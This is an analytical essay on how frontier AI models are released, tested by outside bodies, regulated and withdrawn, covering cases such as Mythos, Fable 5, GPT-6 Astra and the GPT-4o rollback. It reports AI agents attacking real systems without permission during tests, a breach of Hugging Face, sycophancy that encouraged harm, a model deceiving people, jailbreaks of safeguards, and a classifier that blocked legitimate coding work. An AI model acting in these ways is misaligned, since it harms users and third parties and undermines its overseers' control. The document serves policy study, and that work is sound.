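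GPT-Rosalind, launched in April, is a similar programme for biology. OpenAI first limited it to qualified business customers in the United States, then opened it in September to eligible organisations worldwide (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). University laboratories in the United States can apply under a separate plan (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*), but researchers without an institution have no obvious way to get access. The criteria apply to the organisation as much as to the individual scientist, because a company or university can restrict who uses the model and investigate misuse.

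### What early users can reveal

A clean record among vetted users is weak evidence about everyone else. If none of 200 partner organisations had misused Mythos, the 3/*n* rule would suggest that no more than 1.5% of similar organisations would misuse it. That estimate would not apply to criminals, whom Anthropic had deliberately excluded. In terms of the opening example, such a trial might identify far fewer than half of the models that are dangerous in the wrong hands.

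The partners also had Mythos with few cyber restrictions, while the public later got the same kind of model behind classifiers. Project Glasswing was good evidence of how capable the model was, and so of how much damage it could do if the classifiers failed. Anthropic had to test the classifiers separately, by paying people to attack them. A developer that wants to learn about misuse from a restricted stage has to include skilled people who try to misuse the model.

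Restricted stages are better at revealing faults that do not depend on malicious users. Ordinary users will notice if a model refuses legitimate work, misreports what it has done or goes beyond its instructions, and they will try longer and stranger tasks than a test designer would. Even so, large companies with security teams may catch a fault that would do serious damage at a small business.

### Who gets left out

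Giving a few important organisations access protects many others, because a repair to a widely used operating system reaches millions of people who never use the model. This is a good argument for Anthropic's first choices. But Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools, and after two months it had admitted about 200.

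Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent those two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A developer that admits one security company and refuses its rival may decide which of them wins customers. The developer also earns money from those it admits. OpenAI's individual applications and Anthropic's repair tools reduce the disadvantage for smaller defenders, but neither gives them as much choice over how a model is used as a favoured partner has.

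### Leaks

Wider access makes a leak more likely even if almost everyone is trustworthy. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the first partner companies probably had access to Mythos Preview, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 people have access and each has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of letting in an outsider. The chance of at least one leak is 39%, and it rises to 86% with 20,000 people.

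Lindner went further and concluded that China must already have the model. That does not follow from a group of hobbyists getting in, although a state would have more skill and more reason to try. If an outsider uses someone else's login, the developer can cancel it and review what the outsider did, but leaked weights cannot be recalled, as Stability AI found. A developer can therefore keep restricting access to a hosted model after a leak, even though a leak would end a staged release of weights, provided it monitors use closely enough to detect the leak.

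### How long a stage can last

Staging also loses its value if it goes on too long. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. After that, holding back Mythos would do little to keep such capabilities from attackers, while defenders outside the programme would still lack access. Two months later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, though it later released the model with its most dangerous functions restricted.

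This is a strong argument for using the time to repair software and admit more defenders. It supports a general release less well, because a developer can reach many more defenders through vetted access or through tools that return only repairs. It also relies on a forecast about rivals made by a company that profits from moving quickly.

### What would stop the next stage

Staged access works as a gate only if some result would prevent access from expanding to the next stage. Anthropic's posts on Project Glasswing set one condition for general release, which is strong enough safeguards, but give no measure of strength. OpenAI wrote that it expected to broaden access as its identity checks and monitoring improved. Neither company's posts on Glasswing, GPT-5.5-Cyber or GPT-Rosalind name a finding that would stop it from expanding access. Their general frameworks can require them to pause,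 but largely let each company judge whether its own safeguards are adequate.

Anthropic could have promised to follow a simple rule, such as waiting until maintainers had repaired half of the serious open-source flaws it had reported. They had repaired 14% on the figures for 22 May, so the rule would still have prevented release then. That rule might have been too strict for a version that blocks cyber requests, and slow maintainers could have delayed the release for reasons unrelated to the model. A limit on jailbreaks would suit Fable 5 better. For example, Anthropic could agree not to launch if an outside team finds a universal jailbreak, or makes a specified amount of progress towards one, within a fixed number of hours. UK AISI had made some progress towards one when Anthropic launched the model, but without a published limit, nobody outside the company can tell whether that progress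 exceeded what Anthropic had been prepared to accept.

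## Outside testing and legal duties before release

In a *pre-deployment review*, someone other than the developer tests or examines a model before release, but the developer usually decides what to do about the results. For example, UK AISI could tell Anthropic how close it had come to a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Anthropic decided whether to launch. Several governments have also passed laws on what a developer must do before release. Most of these laws require the developer to disclose something, and few let anyone else hold the model back.

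### How an outside review runs

A review begins with an agreement about what the testers will see, how long they will have and what they may publish. In the United States, developers enter these agreements voluntarily. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI.)

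The developer then gives the testers access. According to NIST, developers frequently supply CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other parts of the government can take part, and some of the testing can take place in classified settings. This gives government testers an advantage over private ones, because officials may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a company's staff do not.

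Testers learn more when they can see a model's work as well as its answers. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist who objects to judging safety by the model alone, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the flight will count the task as a success, even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way. Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

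Finally, the testers report to the developer and sometimes to the public. The developer may have some control over the public version. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before it could publish its August 2025 report on GPT-5, and Anthropic could have blocked METR's review of its Opus 4.6 report. The developer can then fix the faults, delay the release or go ahead anyway. The Associated Press notes that the companies can also limit an outside firm's access or stop using the firm, so a firm that hopes to test the next model has some reason to avoid a public dispute about the current one.

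### How long testers get

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from several months previously. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Former employees also complained that OpenAI sometimes released a later version of a model than the one tested. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the versions were essentially the same. METR wrote the same month that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time.

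A simple calculation shows how much a shorter test can matter. Suppose that testers take 60 days on average to find a dangerous capability, and that their chance of finding it is the same each day until they do. The chance that they find it within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/60). Suppose also that the model has a 10% chance of having the capability, and that testers never report it when the model lacks it.

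| Length of test | Chance of finding the capability if it exists | Chance that it exists after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| **7 days** | 11% | 9.0% |
| **30 days** | 39% | 6.3% |
| **180 days** | 95% | 0.6% |

With these invented figures, a developer with a 5% cut-off would need about 45 days of clean testing before release. A single clean week would give it almost no information. Real testers can shorten the search by adding people, automating more of the work or starting on an early version of the model. UK AISI has published a tool, optstop, that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough, which frees computing power for harder questions. These methods don't help much with a danger that testers don't yet know how to look for, and the GPT-4 tester's account suggests that time matters most in such cases.

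### What testers found and when the public heard

NIST reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total shows that developers use the service, but it does not show how many dangers CAISI found or whether any developer delayed a release because of one.

UK AISI has been more open. It found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The finding became public on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling the model out. A company deciding whether to let Astra work on the company's software would have wanted this information at the start of September.

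The developer's own evidence can also change after release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later. The new version explains which alignment tests OpenAI built after training the model, and how its trap tests relate to that training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also adds a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI deserves credit for the correction, but the first customers had a less careful version of the argument.

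Outside testing can also do harm. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* describes a UK AISI test on 28 July in which several models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took action on the live internet against real people and organisations without permission. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. Neither company sold its model in the form AISI tested, and AISI urged caution in interpreting the result. On 1 October, the institute described improvements to the security of its tests and the work it still had to do.

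This happened two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a similar test. With more outside testers, powerful models may run in more places with their safeguards off, so a rule that requires more outside testing should also require testers to contain the models they test.

### The American order of 2 June 2026

The US government considered going further than voluntary agreements. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on an order in the spring, and an early, unsigned draft of it would have made review before release mandatory. A May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by a lobbying firm, says that some industry officials had pushed to cut this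 to 14 days. President Trump said he called off the signing of an earlier version because he did not want the federal government to slow innovation.

The order he signed on 2 June settled on 30 days. The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 directs several agencies to build a secret benchmark of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

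The order counts the 30 days back from the release to *other trusted partners*, not from public release, as many news reports said. Anthropic's partners had Claude Mythos Preview 63 days before the public got Fable 5, so under the order's timetable the government could have had access to a model of that class 93 days before the public did. A developer that skips the partner stage would give the government at most 30 days. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could take part by offering two days.

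The order also does not require the developer to fix anything after a bad result, wait for the agencies to finish or tell the public. Section 3 says that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents agencies from using the order to build a safety gate, although Congress could still create one by law. Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model dangerous mainly in biology would not qualify for the review.

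In an account of the order published on Mondaq, a law firm calls the cut from 90 days to 30 the most significant change in the final text. The firm expects many developers to take part anyway, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputations. That is plausible, and it would give the government some influence without legal authority. But companies would find such informal pressure hard to challenge, and officials could easily apply it unevenly. The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the choice against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was a recent example of such a company, since the Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, and Anthropic had sued.

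### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The official who confirmed this gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August, the day the White House briefed companies, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing.

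More than a month later, the text was still secret. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, outsiders could not tell what standards the government was asking companies to meet. Neither the companies nor the administration had to publish the results of a review or disclose that one had taken place. Sam Altman chose to disclose that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", but he did not say what the reviewers had found.

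There is a good argument for keeping parts of the framework secret. Attackers could learn which methods work from a public benchmark of cyberattacks, and developers could train their models on it, which would make the scores meaningless. But the government could publish the length of the review, the rules for choosing partners and a list of the models it had reviewed without revealing any test questions.

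Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large companies have read the rules and can plan their releases around the review, while a small developer that has not read them cannot prepare for them or decide sensibly whether to opt in.

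### The renamed standards centre

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because Trump told the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Because it promotes American models abroad as well as testing them, it has a reason to be quiet about their faults.

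The Associated Press reported in November that the centre was struggling. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. The government hired and dismissed one director within days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. NIST's page still links to an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but anyone can download and test that model. The public depends much more on the centre for information about American models that nobody else has been allowed to examine.

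In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would start reporting to two White House officials. A White House source attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press quotes critics who fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, and others who think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both groups could be right, and outsiders could judge better if the centre published its results, because they could then see any change in what it reported.

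### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators may fill part of the gap. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outside specialists who work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators can see a model while it is still in training, watch how staff respond to an alarm, and ask questions before anyone has written a report. That would ease the shortage of time, because the review would no longer have to fit into the weeks before a launch.

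Bank supervisors in the United States work in a similar way, permanently assigning examiners to the largest banks. But a bank cannot remove the examiners, and their agency can order it to change its practices, whereas evaluators inside an AI company have only the powers the company grants them.

A wider voluntary pledge followed on 29 September, when the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The accord's layers of control include internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". His administration has not said how it will check whether the companies comply.

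In October, CAISSI, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency added ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, these include working with independent outside evaluators, sharing information about incidents and near misses, and starting or resuming a training run, test or deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. The last practice is a sort of safety gate, but the developer's own leaders decide whether the work goes ahead.

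The two leading companies have asked for binding rules. OpenAI called in September for mandatory national safety rules, and had earlier urged policymakers to give the federal testing centre more money and support. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period before new models are used in AI research. Both companies have a commercial interest in such rules, because a company that already pays for testing is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals must pay too. That does not make the proposals wrong, but legislators should look closely at who would set the standard that models must meet.

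### What the law requires before release

The laws now in force or about to take effect differ most in what happens when a developer produces no evidence. The table's last column covers the government's power over the release itself.

| Rule | What the developer must show | Who decides what is good enough | If the developer shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US order of June 2026** | Nothing, unless it volunteers | The developer | The release goes ahead lawfully |
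| **EU AI Act** | That it has tested the model and has assessed and reduced its major risks | The developer first, then the European Commission | The release is unlawful; the Commission can impose fines and restrict or withdraw the model |
| **California's SB 53** | A published safety framework and a report on the model | The developer | The release is unlawful; a court can impose a fine |
| **New York's RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Similar documents | The developer | As in California |
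| **China's rules on generative AI** | That a public service meets a security standard | The state, partly through numerical pass marks | The service may not open to the public |

Only China requires government approval before launch. In the European Union and the two American states, developers must produce evidence but can release a model without anyone's approval.

### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act does not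 specify how much risk may remain.

The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that gives more detail on some of these duties. A developer that signs its safety chapter promises to write down in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to include a margin for error. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by those criteria. It must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or has searched for evaluators and found none. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model at about the time of release.

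The code is formally a safety-gated rule, and it is strict in one respect, because it covers development and internal use as well as sale. But each developer writes and applies its own criteria. One company could accept a 1-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe while another accepted only 1 in a million, and both could be following the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

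As under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, no authority has to approve the product before it goes on the market. The Commission has strong powers to act afterwards. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of a recall may make developers more careful before release. But the Commission has to find the problem and act on it, and people are using the model in the meantime.

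### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and consider them in release decisions. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When these developers release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

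SB 53 requires a developer to follow whatever framework it has published. California's attorney general could therefore ask a court to decide whether OpenAI followed its own framework when it continued some work on Astra. The law sets no limit on the risk a developer may take, so a company that published a lax framework and followed it would comply. A developer can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because vague commitments are harder to break than precise ones, the law gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks.

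The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered. As a share of revenue, the EU's maximum is at least 15 times as high. The fine alone would not deter a developer that expected to earn more than $1 million from releasing a model a day early.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. The original RAISE Act would have forbidden a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that replaced the ban with duties modelled on California's. New York kept a few stricter provisions, such as requiring developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, where California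 normally allows 15 days.

The ban would have been the only American rule to forbid releasing a model because it was dangerous, but it might have been hard to enforce. Developers would not have needed permission to release a model, so the state would have had to prove in court that the risk was unreasonable. Before 2016, American chemicals law also used the word "unreasonable" for risk, and the Environmental Protection Agency rarely managed to prove it. The state would have had one advantage over the agency, because the bill also required developers to keep detailed records of their tests.

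Disclosure duties can affect a release even if they include no power to stop it. Customers, insurers and journalists can check a published assessment, and a court can compare it with what the company knew. Employees who see a false statement in it have something specific to report. These checks work better for a danger that appears gradually than for one that does its damage in the first week after release.

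### China's numerical pass marks

Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company assesses its own service and files the results with the internet regulator, which can run its own tests. The rules do not apply to a model that a company uses internally and does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they do not address the risks of internal use that METR warned about.

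The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets out what the assessment should measure. It is formally only recommended, but the regulator relies on it to decide whether a service can open. It lists 31 risks, most of them about a model's output, including political content that the state prohibits, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and violations of others' rights. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, draws at least 1,000 of them, and has human reviewers check the model's answers. At least 90% of those answers must be acceptable.

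The standard sets two pass marks for refusals. The company asks the model at least 300 questions that it should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company asks another 300 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5%. The second mark is unusual because a model can fail for being too cautious. The standard therefore limits both errors described at the start, harmful answers and needless refusals.

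To meet the 95% standard on a test of 300 questions, a model can give no more than 15 answers where it should have refused. A model that refuses 97% of such questions in the long run would pass about 98% of the time, and one that refuses 90% would almost never pass. A model that refuses 94%, just below the standard, would still pass by luck a little more than a quarter of the time. A company could raise that chance to more than two thirds by testing the model four times and filing the best result.

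The sample is therefore large enough to catch a plainly bad model, but the standard allows many failures. A service that received 1 million such requests a day and just met the standard would answer 50,000 of them. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, where each answer does limited harm, but it would be far too many for instructions that could help someone start an epidemic. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester would need about 30,000 questions without a failure to show that the model answers no more than one in 10,000 of those requests.

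The result also depends on who writes the questions. A company that draws its sample from its own question bank can train the model on similar questions, and the score then measures how well the model handles familiar wording, not how well it would resist a jailbreak. A refusal rate also does not measure what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

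## Withdrawing a model after release

No test before release catches every fault, so release by default relies on the developer to find and correct the remaining ones in time. If a share *u* of the harm happens before the correction, a harmful release does *uH* of harm instead of *H*, and releasing the model is worthwhile when *p* is below *B* / (*B* + *uH*). When *H* is 10 times *B*, the cut-off is 9.1% if the correction prevents none of the harm, 17% if it prevents half, and 50% if it prevents nine tenths. Quick withdrawal can therefore justify much riskier releases when harm builds up gradually. It helps little against a danger like an engineered epidemic, where a few answers to the wrong person could lead to most of the damage.

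### From a warning to a withdrawal

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is the fullest account of how a developer could correct a release. It adapts the way security teams handle break-ins and divides the developer's options into five kinds. Some of the drawbacks in the table come from this paper.

| Correction | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrict users** | Block abusive accounts, or keep access only for approved customers | Attackers can open new accounts or take over approved ones |
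| **Limit how often people use the model** | Cap the number of requests per hour | Misuse slows down but does not stop |
| **Restrict capabilities** | Filter dangerous answers | The filter also blocks some honest work |
| **Restrict uses** | Forbid use in self-driving cars | The developer has to know what its customers are doing |
| **Shut the model down** | Take it off the market | Everyone loses access, and products built on it may fail |

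Before choosing any of these, the developer has to notice the problem. Its records contain far more than staff can read, and automatic alarms either miss cases or produce too many false positives. Skilled attackers may know how to avoid triggering them. The danger may also appear long after launch, when nobody is looking for it. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that raises its hourly limit on requests after a long period of safe use. Users then find that they can build agents that run without interruption, and the company learns from journalists that some of them have used these agents to destabilise a small country's government.

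When someone outside the developer reports a problem, its seriousness has to be judged, which can take days if the two sides disagree. Someone with authority must then decide whether to shut the model down. A shutdown is certain to reduce revenue and damage the developer's reputation, and it may lead to lawsuits or drive customers to a less careful rival, while the harm it would prevent is often uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to set triggers in advance, name the people who will decide, and make some restrictions automatic where a failure could spread quickly.

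A developer can quickly switch off a model on its own servers, but its customers may not be able to do without it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, before many people had come to rely on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more once other businesses have built products on their models. They suggest arranging substitutes beforehand and exempting customers such as emergency services from some restrictions. In one of their hypothetical cases, however, the company cuts off even its trusted customers because attackers could break into those accounts.

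### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI went through all these steps in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

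OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. For this update, it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this measure probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had seemed beneficial by itself.

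The update did well in OpenAI's measured tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concern was mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery as a problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery before, but its launch process had no test for it. The company launched the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

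The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, and training had already pushed the model towards answers that people like. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The experts were useful because they judged the model by something other than immediate approval, even though they could not say exactly what was wrong.

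OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see the problem from user feedback and its own monitoring. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours, because a faster change might have disrupted the service, and ended about five days after the rollout began.

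During those days, the model endorsed harmful statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report that a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked the model for encouragement and got it. Restoring the old model could not undo what people had already done on the new one's advice. Neither of OpenAI's accounts estimates how many people were harmed.

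OpenAI then changed what could block a launch. Its blocking tests had dealt mainly with harm by malicious users, and it had used its tests for deception and *hallucination* (confidently stated falsehoods) mostly to track progress. It now promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a launch. Indirect measurements or testers' judgement would be enough, even if a user trial had gone well. It also added tests for flattery, planned early trials for volunteers before some launches, and promised to publish the known limitations of even small updates.

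OpenAI's promise lowered the standard of proof for holding back a model, since testers no longer need a bad score to support their concern. Its later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model deceived people, is consistent with that promise. But OpenAI did not say how much concern justifies holding a model back, so the rule still depends on whether managers listen to their testers.

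OpenAI also took the episode as evidence that real use reveals subtle problems that tests miss. But a few thousand volunteers using the update for a week might also have found this problem, if OpenAI had asked them about more than whether they liked the answers.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A year later, the US government forced a withdrawal. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak that got Fable to give information useful in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on an unrelated call with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

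The two sides give different accounts of the next day. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Another source close to the company says Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection.

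At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order under export-control law. It forbade the company to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites an official's account that when Amodei pointed out this effect, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied that it was the goal.

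Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. The official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA found the first changes insufficient and Anthropic had to make more. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, more than 100 of them according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

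According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on rules for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described a narrow technique that had revealed a few simple, already known software flaws. Anthropic later tested weaker models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many of them found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce this, including its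 small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Officials considered the jailbreak a threat to national security. One told Axios that other models did not worry the government in the same way because none had reached Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had immediately tried to fix the problem or paused access. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, called the issue serious but easy to resolve. The government says it ran its own tests, but it does not seem to have published them.

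Many security experts outside both camps sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender might ask. She called the government's response "way out of line" with the findings. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). In the letter, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, they said the government had acted "without any real risk to justify it". iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that the signatories accepted that the models could find flaws and write working attacks, but said that other models could too.

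The experts' view is worth taking seriously, though Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and defenders have an interest in keeping good tools. Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that the answers Amazon obtained added little to what attackers could already do. It is weaker evidence about what else a skilled attacker might have obtained with the same technique, because Fable's underlying model is much more capable than the models that reproduced its answers. Officials had some reason to investigate that possibility, but it is harder to say without the government's test results whether it justified cutting off every user within hours.

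Part of the difficulty was the lack of an agreed scale for jailbreak severity. After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft scale from 0 to 4, which it was developing with Amazon and other partners. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, regardless of the other factors. Anthropic illustrates this with the software flaw Log4Shell. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but one that reveals it today would score zero because every security scanner now detects it.

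Under that rule, the Amazon finding would probably score zero if Anthropic's tests are right. But the company under review wrote the rule, and jailbreaks will score lower as rival models improve, even if attackers in general become more dangerous. The draft guards against one kind of abuse by letting reviewers raise a score but not lower it.

### What "fixed" meant

To fix the problem, Anthropic added a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases, the model might give information too vague to help an attacker.

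Anthropic measured this figure on attempts that used one known technique, so it does not estimate how many other jailbreaks exist or how hard they are to find. The sample excludes new methods, as well as versions of this one changed enough that the classifier no longer recognises them. Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June, but it still expected people to find some jailbreaks.

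A persistent user could also get past a 99% block on the known technique, since 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice, the same wording might fail every time, and Anthropic might notice and block the account. Anthropic's better defence is its claim that the answers that get through are harmless, but that claim is about the answers' content, so it needs evidence other than the blocking rate.

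Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is compatible with the government's earlier dissatisfaction, because safeguards that are strong in general can still be weak against one technique. But according to Herrera and Nolan, the press reported during the dispute that officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer could have met that standard, and the government evidently accepted a lower one.

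The new classifier also blocked more legitimate requests, particularly in ordinary coding and debugging. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of 10 million requests use the technique, and the classifier blocks 99 of them along with 0.1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 legitimate requests, or roughly 100 for each attack it stopped. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model's return, some users found coding more restricted and had basic biology questions blocked. Anthropic promised to make the classifier more precise.

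### The two withdrawals compared

| | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Time to detection** | About three days from the start of the rollout | Two days at most |
| **Time to withdrawal** | About five days from the start of the rollout | Three days from release, and under five hours from the written order |
| **Who decided** | OpenAI | The Commerce Secretary, at President Trump's direction |
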